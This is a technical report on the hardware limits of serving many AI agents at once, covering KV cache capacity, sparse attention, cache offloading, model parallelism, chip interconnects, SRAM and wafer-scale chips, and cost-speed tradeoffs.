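The AgentX medians put coding agents well above the 28% threshold, but the share of time spent decoding depends on averages, and the estimated averages put agents much closer to it. At 35 tokens a second, the median reply of 444 tokens takes 12.7 seconds, and with the median gap of 3.84 seconds an agent would decode 77% of the time. Bandwidth would then limit the rack to about 1,000 agents. A few long waits, however, raise the average gap well above the median. Quilici and colleagues describe the distributions as roughly log-normal, and if a tenth of the gaps exceed a minute, that shape implies an average gap of nearly 40 seconds. The spread of reply lengths similarly implies an average reply of about 1,000 tokens,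 which takes 29 seconds to write. With these averages, agents decode a little over 40% of the time.

For agents that write 1,000 tokens per turn, memory capacity becomes the limit when the average wait exceeds about 75 seconds. A large test suite could take that long, and most training runs take far longer.

The threshold is as uncertain as the bandwidth estimate it depends on. If the rack could read caches at 90% of its published bandwidth, 2,600 agents could decode at once. Capacity would then limit agents that decode less than 90% of the time, which means those that wait an average of more than just over three seconds per 1,000-token reply. This would include ordinary coding agents. The rule is also slightly optimistic because it assumes that agents spread their decoding evenly. When more than the average number decode at once, they all slow down.

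Adding memory increases the space for cache by a larger percentage than it increases total memory, because the model's weights take up a fixed amount of space. B300 chips have 50% more HBM than B200s. In tests with DeepSeek V4 Pro, Quilici and colleagues found room for about 43 million tokens of cache in the HBM of a B300 system and 22 million in that of a B200 system. With 384 sessions running at once, 91% of the B300 system's input was already cached in HBM, compared with 73% for the B200 system with 196 sessions. In a separate comparison of GB300 and GB200 racks, SemiAnalysis attributes a 2.31-fold gain in performance per dollar at moderate speeds to the extra memory, which made room for an arrangement of chips that the older rack could not fit.

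### Moving or deleting the caches of waiting agents

Operators can keep fewer caches in HBM, read less of each cache, or make the caches smaller. The table applies the main methods to the example rack.

| Method | Saves | Caches that fit in HBM | Agents that can decode at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 2,900 | 800 |
| Moving or deleting the caches of waiting agents | Capacity | 2,900, all for active agents | 800 |
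| Sparse attention that reads 2,048 tokens per step | Bandwidth | Somewhat under 2,900 | More than fit |
| Sparse attention with most of the cache in host memory | Both | Many more than 2,900 | Depends on transfers from host memory |
| 4-bit instead of 8-bit cache | Both | 5,700 | 1,600 |
| Summarising that halves the average context | Both | 5,700 | 1,600 |
| Hybrid model with linear attention (Kimi K3) | Both | 7,800 | 1,700 |

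Host memory is the ordinary memory attached to a server's main processors. It is slower than HBM, but reloading a long cache from it is much faster than recomputing the cache. Quilici and colleagues describe a system for AMD chips that reloads the cache for 32,000 tokens in about 0.32 seconds, compared with about 2.5 seconds to recompute it. For DeepSeek V4, developers of vLLM reported that offloading the cache to host memory gave 81.7% higher output throughput and 46.6% lower average latency than recomputation.

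Servers that offload caches usually copy every cache to host memory as they create it, so host memory adds much capacity only if it is 1.5 to 3 times as large as the HBM set aside for caches. On H200s, which have less HBM, Quilici and colleagues found that relying heavily on host memory made latency unreasonable as the number of users grew. With ordinary attention, an agent's whole cache must also be back in HBM before the agent can write. According to vLLM, HBM therefore still limits how many requests can run at once.

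Reloading a cache can also fail when memory is nearly full. LMCache, a program that manages caches outside HBM, used to reserve space for an agent's whole cache before loading any of it. In a test with 32 simultaneous requests and contexts above 100,000 tokens, the waiting requests together reserved all the space, and the system stopped after completing 28 requests. A version that reserves space piece by piece completed 120.

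A server with no spare host memory can delete a cache and repeat the prefill later. Recomputing 128,000 tokens uses the example rack's full arithmetic capacity for about 57 milliseconds at published speed, or 88 at Epoch AI's 65% efficiency. Keeping the cache takes up 1/2,900 of the available memory. If the rack is short of memory, using the whole rack for 88 milliseconds displaces as much work as holding one cache for about 250 seconds, so deleting the cache is more efficient for waits longer than about four minutes. Anthropic's default cache lifetime is five minutes, according to Quilici and colleagues, though the similarity may be a coincidence.

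How the server handles caches matters most when copies wait for experiments. Suppose each copy writes 1,000 tokens and then waits an hour for a training run. It decodes 0.8% of the time, so bandwidth would be enough for about 100,000 copies, but only 2,900 caches fit in memory. If the server deletes the caches, the rack can recompute about 41,000 of them an hour, so arithmetic again becomes the limit, at roughly 40,000 copies. If the server stores the caches on disk instead, the rack could serve all 100,000 copies, but it would need 450 TB of storage that delivers 125 GB a second. The experiments would also need their own chips, which may run out long before the rack reaches its limit.

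FundaAI reports that DeepSeek already keeps caches on solid-state disks at scale and that more than 95% of its agents' input hits the cache. It says DeepSeek V4's small caches make this practical. The newsletter focuses on the disk market and gives no figure for how many more agents DeepSeek can serve as a result.

### Reading only part of each cache

With sparse attention, a small component called an indexer scores the earlier tokens, and the model attends only to those with the highest scores. DeepSeek-V3.2 selects 2,048 tokens at each step, which cuts the main cache reads to about a sixtieth in a context of 128,000 tokens. The server still has to keep the whole cache, because the next token may need a different selection. Zhang's survey of such methods also describes them as keeping the full cache.

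Sparse attention therefore shifts the limit from memory bandwidth to memory capacity, which can limit the number of agents even if they write continuously. LMSYS observed this with GLM-5.1, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on eight H200s. Throughput stopped rising early as LMSYS added requests, because the requests' caches had filled the HBM. *ESS* (2025), by a team at Baidu, identifies the same problem in DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp.

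Both groups respond by moving most of the cache to host memory. This works better than it would with ordinary attention because the chips fetch only the selected tokens. LMSYS's system, HiSparse, gives each request a small buffer in HBM for recently used tokens. When the indexer selects a token outside the buffer, the chip copies it from host memory and discards the least recently used one. Consecutive steps often select the same tokens, so a buffer of 4,096 tokens needs far fewer transfers than one of 2,048.

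In the GLM-5.1 test, with inputs of 32,000 tokens and outputs of 8,000, HiSparse more than tripled throughput at 256 simultaneous requests. LMSYS measured gains of up to five times for long contexts on H20s, chips that NVIDIA made for the Chinese market. With few requests, HiSparse was somewhat slower than leaving everything in HBM, because the transfers took time and memory was not short. The gain may also depend on the software. Quilici and colleagues say that recent work on HiSparse for long contexts adds capacity but does not yet raise throughput with many simultaneous requests.

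vLLM built a version that leaves caches in HBM until space runs short and then moves out the oldest parts first. With it, eight H200s could run GLM-5.3 at its full context of a million tokens, which they could not do before. The server was tight on memory from the start. GLM-5.3 builds on a model with 744 billion parameters, and at 8 bits each, that many would take up about two-thirds of the server's 1.1 TB.

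Host memory does not fully remove the capacity limit. The indexer needs a short entry for every earlier token, and vLLM's *HiSparse concurrency calculator* assumes these entries stay in HBM for all active requests. GLM-5.3 keeps them small by using one indexer for every four layers. According to the machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka, this sharing cuts the arithmetic per token 2.9-fold at a million tokens but does not shrink the cache in the same proportion. Speculative decoding also takes up extra memory. If the draft model proposes three tokens at a time, the buffer must hold five times the number of selected tokens instead of twice.

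### Making every cache smaller

A smaller cache takes less memory and needs less bandwidth to read. Storing each value in 4 bits instead of 8 roughly doubles both counts for the example rack, at some risk to accuracy. The threshold stays at about 28%, because both sides of the rule grow together. Zhao and Liu doubt that using fewer bits can help much more, and they see 2 bits as the likely limit.

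Hybrid models save more memory by replacing ordinary attention in some layers with linear attention, which stores a fixed amount of data regardless of context length. The weights of Kimi K3, a hybrid model, take up 1.4 TB at 4 bits, but the rack could still hold about 7,800 of its 128,000-token contexts, not counting the memory needed for the fixed data. That data can take up a lot of memory. When the AI software company Helix ran the hybrid model GLM-5.3-Flash, the memory reserved for it surprised the company more than the size of the weights did.

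The fixed data is also harder to reuse. It combines everything the layer has read so far, so if the server loses it, the model has to process the whole text again. Servers therefore save checkpoints. Quilici and colleagues report that saving them unconditionally in ATOM, AMD's serving program, reduced throughput by 17.5% on traffic that never reused them, and that spacing them out avoided the loss. In SGLang, by contrast, checkpoints for one such design raised throughput by 11% in a test where 92.4% of the input was already in the cache.

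A similar problem affects layers that attend only to the most recent tokens. ATOM at first deleted the short caches of these layers in DeepSeek V4, and without them it could not use the long caches it had kept. When the developers changed this, the share of input read from the cache rose from 5.6% to 96.45% on the same AgentX sessions.

Agents can also shorten the context by replacing older text with a summary, which developers call compaction. If this halved the average context to 64,000 tokens, the rack could hold about 5,700 agents. The server has to run prefill on the new summary, but that takes little arithmetic compared with running it on the original text. The larger problem is that the summary may omit a detail the agent needs later, such as why an earlier experiment failed. Training can prepare a model for this, and SemiAnalysis' *Inference Dashboard / Model* lists reinforcement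 learning with compaction among the techniques behind GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3.

DeepSeek has reduced the cache furthest by combining compression with sparse attention. According to 4o4 AI's summary of the company's technical report, V4 needs 27% of the arithmetic and 10% of the cache memory that V3.2 needs at a million tokens. Wccftech's *DeepSeek Aims At Memory Shortage With Latest AI Model* warns that such compression can make a model miss specific details in a long text, but describes this as a risk, not a measured failure. The risk would be especially high for a research agent that has to find one wrong setting in a long log.

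DeepSeek also advertises a smaller cache for V4.1-Flash, a later model with 552 billion parameters. The main part reportedly takes 890 bytes per token, about a fortieth of K2.6's. At that size, the example rack's HBM could hold more than 100,000 contexts of 128,000 tokens, compared with 2,900 for K2.6 and about 100 if K2.6 used standard attention.

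## How links between chips limit the serving of frontier-size models

The agent counts for the GB200 rack treat its 72 chips as one very large chip, which is reasonable only because fast links join them. NVIDIA's standard servers have eight chips and can barely hold the largest models. Kimi K3's 1.4 TB of weights fill nearly all of the 1.44 TB of memory in a server with eight B200s. Even if no memory were reserved for working space, the server would have room for only about 25 contexts of 128,000 tokens, or 3 per chip. The rack has room for 7,800, or more than 100 per chip, because it spreads one copy of the weights across nine times as many chips.

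Spreading a model across chips also saves memory bandwidth, because each chip reads only part of the shared weights. *InferenceX v2* (Patel, Quilici and Shan, 2026) gives the example of 32 chips that share one copy of DeepSeek R1, a 671-billion-parameter model. Each chip reads about 21 billion parameters per step. If the same chips formed four separate servers, each with its own copy, each chip would read about 84 billion. However, chips that share a copy must send each other data throughout the calculation, and the amount depends on how the operator splits the model.

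### Three ways to split a model

The amounts below are for DeepSeek-V3, which has the same design as R1. Between its 61 layers, the model represents each token as a list of about 7,000 numbers, called the hidden state. At 16 bits per number, this takes 14 KB.

In tensor parallelism, every chip holds a slice of every weight matrix and computes a partial result for every token. The chips have to add these results together before they can continue, which happens up to twice per layer, or 122 times per token. With a common method of adding the results, eight chips send a total of about 196 KB per token each time, or 24 MB for all layers. An H100 sends its share of the 196 KB in about 0.05 microseconds, far less than Erdil's base delay of 30 microseconds. The delay is longer than the transfer unless the batch contains more than about 550 tokens.

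In expert parallelism, each chip holds whole experts. A chip sends each token's hidden state to the chips that hold that token's experts, which send back their results. DeepSeek-V3 uses eight of 256 experts for each token, plus one that every token uses. If the chips send hidden states at 8 bits and return results at 16 bits, each token generates 63 KB of outgoing and 126 KB of returning traffic per layer, or 11.5 MB for all 61 layers. Bandwidth limits this exchange when batches are large, and delay limits it when they are small.

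Small batches also spread the work unevenly. A batch of four tokens activates at most 32 of the 256 experts, so some chips may be idle while others are busy. Patel and colleagues therefore find tensor parallelism faster for batches of up to 16. At a batch size of around 32, more than half of the experts are active, and it is better to give each chip whole experts while still splitting attention across all chips. For batches of 128 or more, it is best to give every chip its own copy of the attention weights and its own group of agents.

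In pipeline parallelism, each stage is a chip or group of chips that holds several complete layers and passes the hidden states to the next stage. With eight stages, a token crosses the links seven times and creates only about 0.1 MB of traffic. Even slow links can handle this, but each token must go through every stage in order, so adding stages does not make an individual agent faster. It also requires more agents running at once, because each stage is idle unless it has its own batch.

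| Method | What the chips exchange | Traffic per token | What usually limits it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tensor parallelism, 8 chips | Partial results, up to twice per layer | 24 MB | Delay |
| Expert parallelism | Hidden states to and from nine experts in each layer | 11.5 MB | Bandwidth in large batches, delay in small ones |
| Pipeline parallelism, 8 stages | Hidden states, once between stages | 0.1 MB | Rarely either |

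Operators often combine the methods. DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-V3 with 16 pipeline stages and spread the experts over 64 chips in eight servers, but did not use tensor parallelism (*DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*, 2024). *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025) explains that tensor parallelism was inefficient on DeepSeek's H800s, a version of the H100 that NVIDIA made with slower links to comply with export rules. DeepSeek still uses it selectively for inference, where it shortens the wait for each token.

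### Scale-up domains

A scale-up domain is a group of chips with links fast enough to serve one model together. Data travels between domains over a slower network, usually InfiniBand or Ethernet. The speeds on NVIDIA's specification sheets for NVLink, its link technology, are totals for both directions, so the H100's 900 GB/s is 450 GB/s each way and the B200's 1,800 GB/s is 900 GB/s each way. The table uses one-way speeds.

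| System | Chips in the domain | Speed per chip, one way (GB/s) |
|---|---|---|
| H800 server | 8 | 200 (about 160 achieved) |
| H100 server | 8 | 450 |
| B200 or B300 server | 8 | 900 |
| GB200 or GB300 rack | 72 | 900 |
| Huawei CloudMatrix 384 | 384 | 110–210 achieved in expert exchanges |
| Network outside NVIDIA's domains | Thousands | 50–100 |

The B200 server and the GB200 rack link their chips at the same speed, but the rack links nine times as many chips. If an operator spreads a model over nine B200 servers, most of the traffic has to travel between servers, which is 9 to 18 times slower.

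Huawei uses a much larger domain. *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (Zuo, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes a system of 384 Ascend 910 chips and 192 ordinary processors that fills 16 racks, four of which contain only switches. The chips sit in servers of eight. Bandwidth between servers is less than 3% lower than within a server, and latency is less than a microsecond higher. Each chip consists of two dies with separate connections to the network. In an exchange among 256 dies, each die achieved 54 GB/s when sending tokens to experts and 103 GB/s when returning the results. A chip's two dies together therefore reach about 110 to 210 GB/s, which is several times the speed of a typical InfiniBand connection but well below NVLink's published 900 GB/s.

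Google's AI chips, called TPUs, link directly only to their neighbours in a grid. The grid can include thousands of chips, but data for a distant chip must pass through the ones in between. This layout suits regular exchanges between neighbours better than the scattered traffic of expert parallelism. In February 2026, Patel and colleagues named Google, Amazon and NVIDIA as the only companies whose AI chips were running in rack-scale systems, a list that leaves out Huawei.

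### An expert exchange inside and outside the domain

Zhao and colleagues, who work at DeepSeek, calculate how fast DeepSeek-V3 could write if only the links limited it. In their example, each chip holds one expert per layer and handles 32 tokens at a time:

1. Each token causes 189 KB of traffic per layer, so a chip has to transfer about 6 MB for 32 tokens.
2. This takes 121 microseconds over 400 Gbit/s InfiniBand, which carries 50 GB/s, and 6.7 microseconds over the links of a GB200 rack.
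3. The server divides the agents into two groups, and one group uses the links while the other computes. Each group therefore waits for two exchanges per layer, which take 242 or 13.4 microseconds.
4. Over 61 layers, this adds up to 14.8 or 0.82 milliseconds per token, for a maximum serial speed of 67 or about 1,200 tokens a second.

The 18-fold difference assumes that transfers start instantly. Zhao and colleagues also measured delays of 2.8 to 3.7 microseconds over InfiniBand and 3.3 over NVLink for a 64-byte message to arrive, so the much faster NVLink had almost no advantage at that size. Adding one such delay for sending the tokens and one for returning the results lowers the InfiniBand limit from 67 to 64 tokens a second and halves the rack's limit to about 610.

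Measured times for exchanges over InfiniBand are close to the calculated ones. For 128 tokens per chip and eight experts per token, the same method gives 430 microseconds at 50 GB/s. Zuo and colleagues cite DeepSeek's published results, in which the exchange took 554 microseconds on 256 H800s. On CloudMatrix, it took 301 microseconds with 256 dies.

Another Huawei test supports the claim that its faster network leaves less waiting time to eliminate. When the agents were split into two groups, so that one computed while the other communicated, CloudMatrix's decode throughput rose by only 6% to 9%. Zuo and colleagues compare this with the 35% gain that SGLang's developers reported on H100s.

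Model designers can also reduce the traffic. On the H800, the NVLink connections within a server are about four times as fast as the InfiniBand connections between servers. DeepSeek-V3 therefore chooses each token's eight experts from at most four servers. During training, a chip sends the token once to each of these servers, where NVLink passes it on to the right chips. This at least halves the InfiniBand traffic compared with sending the token to eight servers. However, up to 20 of the H800's processing units have to handle communication instead of the model's arithmetic.

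Whether links limit the number of agents depends on the length of the agents' contexts. As a context grows, the traffic between chips per token stays the same, but the chips must read a larger cache. The table compares the rack to 72 chips in separate servers, using the earlier agent counts for Kimi K2.6 and assuming that the model sends as much data per token as DeepSeek-V3. To give each agent 35 tokens a second, the chips must finish each step within 28.6 milliseconds.

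| Agents on 72 chips | Average context (tokens) | Exchange time per step in the rack | Exchange time over 400 Gbit/s InfiniBand |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12,000 | 8,500 | 2.1 ms | 38 ms |
| 2,600 | 128,000 | 0.5 ms | 8.3 ms |
| 800 | 128,000 | 0.1 ms | 2.6 ms |

With short contexts, the slower network could not keep up. With long contexts, memory bandwidth allows far fewer agents, so the network carries less data and would take up 9% to 29% of each step. The chips could overlap some of that time with other work. These times leave out fixed delays, but they suggest that long-running agents need fast links less than a chat service does.

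K2.6 is also small enough to run within one server, which avoids the slower network. If eight B200s read memory at 90% of their published bandwidth, they could serve about 190 agents with 128,000-token contexts, or 24 per chip. The rack could serve 36 per chip under the same assumption. The rack's larger domain therefore allows about 50% more agents per chip for K2.6, while for K3 it raises the number of contexts per chip from about 3 to more than 100.

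### Delay as a limit of its own

Davies, Crago and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient LLM Inference*, treat delay separately from bandwidth. Their model, LIMINAL, extends the two-line model of arithmetic and memory time with a third term:

step time = the larger of arithmetic time and memory time + synchronisation delay

Synchronisation delay is the time chips spend waiting for each other, excluding the time spent moving data. Davies and colleagues at NVIDIA assume three exchanges per layer, each with a delay of 0.2 microseconds in groups of fewer than 16 chips and 1.5 microseconds in larger groups.

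The delay is short but occurs many times per token. Llama 3 405B, an older model that uses all its parameters for each token, needs three exchanges in each of its 126 layers, or 378 in total. These take 0.57 milliseconds in a group of 128 chips. If each chip reads 4 TB a second, reading the model's 385 GB of weights takes another 0.75 milliseconds. At a total of 1.32 milliseconds per token, one agent could receive about 760 tokens a second, close to the 776 that LIMINAL gives for a context of 4,000 tokens.

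If the chips had stacked memory with 30 TB/s of bandwidth, reading the weights would take only 0.1 milliseconds, but the exchanges would still take 0.57 milliseconds. Serial speed would rise to about 1,500 tokens a second, which is only double the speed for 7.5 times the bandwidth. Davies and colleagues likewise find that doubling or quadrupling today's bandwidth helps a great deal, but that further increases help less and less because of delay.

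Adding chips has a similar effect. In LIMINAL, Llama 3 405B reaches 86 tokens a second on 8 chips, 290 on 32 and 776 on 128, so sixteen times as many chips make the agent nine times as fast. Engineers might expect a smaller gain, since they usually try to keep tensor parallelism within a small group. With today's memory, 128 chips were faster than 8 even when Davies and colleagues raised the delay in the larger group to several microseconds.

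LIMINAL gives an upper bound, and its assumed delays are optimistic because they come from specialised hardware and the model leaves out software overhead. In DeepSeek's measurements, even a 64-byte message took at least 2.8 microseconds. Erdil's figure for a complete exchange between eight H100s is 30 microseconds, 20 times LIMINAL's 1.5. At 30 microseconds each, the exchanges alone would limit Llama 3 405B to fewer than 90 tokens a second.

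Better software can remove some of the delay. Zuo and colleagues had Huawei's chips write directly into one another's memory, because the usual copying engine took too long to start. SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX Articles* describes TileRT, a program that runs the whole decoding step as one continuous task instead of starting many small ones. On one server with eight B200s, it reached up to 500 tokens a second for one user of GLM-5, a model with 744 billion parameters, which was about three times the speed of the alternative. Wafer-scale chips go further by replacing many of the links with connections on one piece of silicon.

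Synchronisation delay between chips affects the number of agents much less than their speed. LIMINAL also estimates throughput for agents with 128,000-token contexts when their caches fill all the available memory. Each chip in the example reads its 96 GB of memory in 24 milliseconds, so an agent receives about 42 tokens a second however many chips work together. For DeepSeek-V3, synchronising a group of 128 chips adds only 0.27 milliseconds to the 24-millisecond read time. Even at 30 microseconds per exchange, it would add 5.5 milliseconds and slow the agents by less than a fifth.

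Sharing the weights has a larger effect in the opposite direction. Dividing LIMINAL's total throughput by the speed of each agent gives 33 agents on 8 chips (4 per chip) and about 2,700 on 128 chips (21 per chip). The weights take up most of the memory on 8 chips but only about 5% on 128. A group of 72 chips gets nearly all of this benefit, at about 20 agents per chip.

### How much of the GB200 rack's lead comes from its links

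In February 2026, SemiAnalysis published *InferenceX v2*, a benchmark that used nearly 1,000 chips from NVIDIA and AMD. Patel and colleagues report that a GB200 rack achieved up to 55 times the performance of H100s at a serial speed of 75 tokens a second. They state the precision next to similar figures but not next to this one. At 116 tokens a second, the GB200 rack using 4-bit numbers achieved up to 98 times the performance of the H100 using 8-bit numbers. The newer GB300 rack was up to 100 times as fast as the H100 with the same difference in precision, and up to 65 times as fast when both used 8-bit numbers.

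These ratios compare throughput at a fixed serial speed. They become very large near the older chip's maximum speed, because it can then serve only a few users at once. Newer systems cost more, but Patel and colleagues found that they still produced 9.7 times as many tokens per dollar as the H100 at 40 tokens a second and 65 times as many at 116. For an agent working unattended at about 35 tokens a second, the ratio would be closer to 9.7.

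Comparing the GB200 with the B200 gives the best evidence of the links' effect, because both have the same compute die. At 60 tokens a second, each chip in the GB200 rack produced just under three times as many tokens as a B200 in ordinary servers. At 130 tokens a second, the advantage nearly disappeared because the batches were small enough for eight chips to handle, so the rack's extra links added little. The B300 and GB300 similarly performed alike at high speeds, because the few tokens moving between chips did not fill even the slower network.

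If the links account for a factor of three, other differences must account for a factor of about 18. The B200 has 2.4 times the H100's memory bandwidth, and storing weights in 4 bits instead of 8 halves the weight data it has to read. If the 55-fold comparison used these formats, together they could explain a factor of about five. The rest would come from faster arithmetic, better software and the H100's difficulty in reaching 75 tokens a second at all. This split is rough because the factors interact and the measurements were at slightly different serial speeds. Even the factor of three may overstate the links' share, since the GB200 also has a faster connection to its host processors.

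Software can change such ratios greatly on the same chips and links. DeepSeek R1 supports multi-token prediction, a form of speculative decoding in which extra parts of the model propose the next tokens. On GB300 racks at 150 tokens a second, turning it on cut the cost of a million tokens 21-fold, from $2.35 to $0.11.

NVIDIA itself credits both its software and its hardware for the GB300 rack's lead over Hopper, the generation that includes the H100. AMD's *The Many Aspects of Inference Performance* (2026) objects that NVIDIA's chart compares a 4-bit system using multi-token prediction with an 8-bit one. AMD claims that its MI355X often matches the GB300 rack when both run in the same mode. AMD has an obvious interest in this conclusion, and Patel and colleagues found the MI355X well behind NVIDIA's chips in tests that combined 4-bit numbers with expert parallelism across servers.

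The benchmark also differs from the work of research agents. It used random text in single requests with prefix caching turned off, so the systems processed every input from the start. Agents that return to long cached histories depend more on memory, so the factor of 55 is a poor guide to how many more of them a rack can run.

### Prefill and decode on separate machines

With chunked prefill, each chunk delays the agents that are writing. Many operators instead use disaggregated serving, which runs prefill and decode on separate groups of chips. They can then choose the batch size and the way of splitting the model separately for each stage. Patel and colleagues found that disaggregated serving produced more tokens per chip than a single server at almost all serial speeds on NVIDIA's systems. On AMD's MI355X, it helped only at low speeds, probably because the software was immature.

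Zuo and colleagues report that DeepSeek, using the method on H800s, gave each prefill group 32 chips and each decode group 144. In their own test, Huawei's engineers used 96 chips for prefill, in groups of 16, and a single group of 160 for decode. Each of the decode group's 320 dies held one expert per layer. These experts included 32 copies of the shared expert and 32 spare copies of other experts, which help to balance the load.

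The best ratio of prefill to decode groups depends on the work. For requests with 8,000 new input tokens and 1,000 output tokens, Patel and colleagues used up to four prefill groups per decode group to maximize throughput, and up to four decode groups per prefill group to reach high serial speeds. Prefix caching also shifts the balance towards decode, so a chip stock running long-lived agents would use most of its chips for decode.

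Running prefill and decode on separate chips creates new traffic, because the prefill chips have to send the finished KV cache to the decode chips. Patel and colleagues estimate that the cache for 8,192 tokens of DeepSeek R1 is about 500 MB at 8-bit precision. At the model's 35 KB per token, it should be about 290 MB, so their estimate is closer to the size of a 16-bit cache. Sending 290 MB takes about 6 milliseconds over 400 Gbit/s InfiniBand.

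An agent with 128,000 tokens of context has a 4.5 GB cache, which takes 90 milliseconds to send over one such connection. At the median reply length and gap between turns in the AgentX sessions, 1,000 agents would take about 60 turns a second. If the system moved the whole cache on every turn, this would cause 270 GB/s of traffic, less than 8% of what 72 such connections can carry. The transfers still lengthen the wait for the first token of each reply. In tests of DeepSeek V4 Pro on the same agent sessions, SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX Research* found that the GB200 and GB300 racks differed in this wait but not in how fast they then wrote tokens.

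Zhao and colleagues warn that loading caches from host memory can fill the connection between a server's main processors and its AI chips. InfiniBand traffic uses the same connection, so expert exchanges may slow down. An operator who moves many waiting agents' caches to host memory would have to allow for this slowdown.

CloudMatrix avoids part of the problem by storing caches in a pool of host memory that every chip can reach at the same speed over the fast network. An agent can then resume on any free chip, whereas in most systems it has to return to the machine that holds its cache. In Huawei's tests with 4,000-token inputs, reusing 90% of the input from this pool raised prefill throughput 2.28-fold over recomputing everything. Reading the pool over the fast network gave up to 1.52 times the throughput of reading it over the ordinary data-centre network.

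## Fast serial thinking on SRAM-heavy and wafer-scale chips

Most of the agent counts so far assume that each agent writes 35 tokens a second. An operator might prefer fewer but faster agents, because copies cannot split up reasoning in which each step depends on the last. Three things limit a single agent's speed: reading the weights for each token, waiting for other chips, and fixed overheads such as starting each calculation. Splitting the model across more chips shortens the reading but lengthens the waiting, so every model has a maximum speed on a given kind of hardware, however much the operator spends.

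### The maximum speed on ordinary AI chips

Erdil derives this maximum from a simplified model of short-context decoding, for models that use all their parameters for each token:

time per token = layers × exchanges per layer × 2 × delay × (√chips − 1) + bytes of weights ÷ (chips × memory bandwidth)

The delay is the time a message takes to pass between two neighbouring chips, about 1 microsecond. The square root appears because chips that split each weight matrix in both directions exchange results with only some of the other chips. The formula omits arithmetic time because arithmetic takes less time than reading the weights for batches up to about 300.

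Llama 3 70B has 80 layers, needs four exchanges in each and takes up 140 GB at 16 bits. The formula gives these times on H100s:

| H100s | Reading the weights | Exchanges | Time per token | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 5.3 ms | 1.2 ms | 6.5 ms | 155 |
| 26 | 1.6 ms | 2.6 ms | 4.3 ms | 235 |
| 104 | 0.4 ms | 5.9 ms | 6.3 ms | 159 |

Beyond 26 chips, the agent gets slower. The best number for other models and chips follows from setting the derivative of the formula to zero:

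best number of chips = (bytes of weights ÷ (memory bandwidth × layers × exchanges per layer × delay))^(2/3)

At that number, the time per token for a large model is roughly proportional to the cube root of the ratio of weight size to bandwidth, and to the delay to the two-thirds power. Doubling the bandwidth therefore makes an agent 26% faster, while halving the delay makes it 59% faster.

Because larger models also have more layers, Erdil concludes that the time per token grows roughly as the square root of the number of parameters. Google's PaLM models with 8, 62 and 540 billion parameters took at least 4, 13 and 32 milliseconds per token. Scaled up from the smallest model's time, the rule's predictions for the other two are 11 and 33 milliseconds.

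Erdil's full model adds caches, link bandwidth, 4 microseconds to start each calculation and at least 6.8 microseconds for each exchange. With speculative decoding, it gives a maximum of 122 tokens a second for Llama 3.1 405B on 48 H100s. The LIMINAL model from NVIDIA's researchers gives 776 tokens a second for a model of the same size without speculative decoding, largely because it assumes a delay of 1.5 microseconds per exchange. Predictions of serial speed depend heavily on this delay, which specification sheets usually omit.

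New generations of chips have raised the maximum speed slowly. For Llama 3 70B at 8 bits, Erdil's model gives 105 tokens a second on NVIDIA's V100, 132 on the A100 and 152 on the H100. The H100 has three times the A100's arithmetic speed and 1.7 times its bandwidth, but runs an agent only 15% faster.

### What extra speed costs

Erdil also calculated the cheapest way to reach each speed, assuming that an H100 rents for $2 an hour. In one efficient arrangement, 54 chips serve 247 users of DeepSeek-V3 at 116 tokens a second each, for $1.10 per million tokens. The maximum speed is 215 tokens a second, which takes 14 chips for a single user. At the same rent, a million tokens would cost about $36. An agent running at the maximum speed is therefore not quite twice as fast, but it costs 33 times as much per token and uses chips that could run 64 of the slower agents.

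This is the extreme end of the curve, and an operator could stop well short of it. The curve is steep because link bandwidth is limited. Each exchange over the links carries data for every agent in the batch, so fast serving requires small batches, which raise the cost per token. With unlimited link bandwidth, serving at maximum speed would cost only about three times as much per token as the cheapest possible serving.

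Speculative decoding is a cheaper way to gain speed. If the large model accepts 80% of the draft model's tokens, each pass of the large model can yield up to five tokens on average. For Llama 3.1 405B, speculative decoding raises the speed of Erdil's efficient arrangement from 35 to 71 tokens a second and its cost from $6.54 to $7.33 per million tokens.

Erdil could explain the speeds that providers offered in 2024 only by assuming that a token's value to customers grows with about the cube of its delivery speed. Customers would then pay up to eight times as much per token for twice the speed. But those customers were mostly people waiting for an answer, and an operator of unattended agents may value speed much less.

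### Keeping the weights in SRAM

Groq and Cerebras designed chips around SRAM, the memory built into the processor. SRAM delivers data far faster than HBM, but it takes up chip area that could hold arithmetic units, so each chip has little of it.

Groq's first chip has 0.23 GB of SRAM, which it reads at 80 TB/s, and no HBM. Holding Kimi K2.6's 500 GB of weights would take about 2,200 of these chips. The chip has 24 times the H100's bandwidth, but Erdil found that Groq's service was generally only two to three times as fast as the fastest provider using NVIDIA chips. The simplified model predicts a similar speedup of about 2.9 times, the cube root of 24.

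Groq's design is also meant to reduce the delay. On most systems, a chip has to request data, wait for confirmation and compete with other traffic for the link. NVIDIA, which now sells a newer version of the chip, says Groq's software plans every calculation and transfer down to the clock cycle before the model starts running. Each chip can therefore send a result in 320-byte pieces as soon as they are ready, and the receiving chip uses them on arrival.

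Cerebras goes further and makes a whole silicon wafer into one chip. Manufacturers normally cut a wafer into dozens of chips, which have to communicate over external links. Cerebras's WSE-3 has 900,000 cores with SRAM next to them. The table compares it with the H100, using the makers' arithmetic and memory figures as collected in *The xPU-athalon* (Golden, Wu and colleagues, 2026).

| Quantity | WSE-3 | H100 | One WSE-3 in H100s |
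|---|---|---|---|
| Peak arithmetic (trillion operations/s, sparse for the H100) | 125,000 | 1,979 | 63 |
| Memory bandwidth (TB/s) | 21,000 | 3.35 | 6,270 |
| Memory capacity (GB) | 44 | 80 | 0.55 |
| External links, one way (GB/s) | 150 | 450 | 0.33 |

A wafer-scale chip has no single H100-equivalent, because the figure depends on the metric. The weights of K2.6 need twelve wafers, which equal about 75,000 H100s by memory bandwidth, 760 by arithmetic and fewer than 7 by memory capacity. That leaves only 28 GB for caches, enough for six agents with 128,000 tokens of context each. A GB200 rack has less than 0.3% of the wafers' bandwidth but can hold 2,900 such contexts. Holding that many in SRAM would take about 305 wafers.

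Cerebras serves large models with pipeline parallelism, using each wafer as one stage. This suits the wafer's slow external links, but keeping twelve stages busy takes at least twelve agents. The wafers have room for only six long contexts, so at least half the wafers would be idle at any moment. Owen (2026), in *How Cerebras runs a 3T-parameter model on 44 GB chips*, quotes the company's conclusion from serving Kimi K3: "the size of on-chip memory sets the ceiling on concurrent requests."

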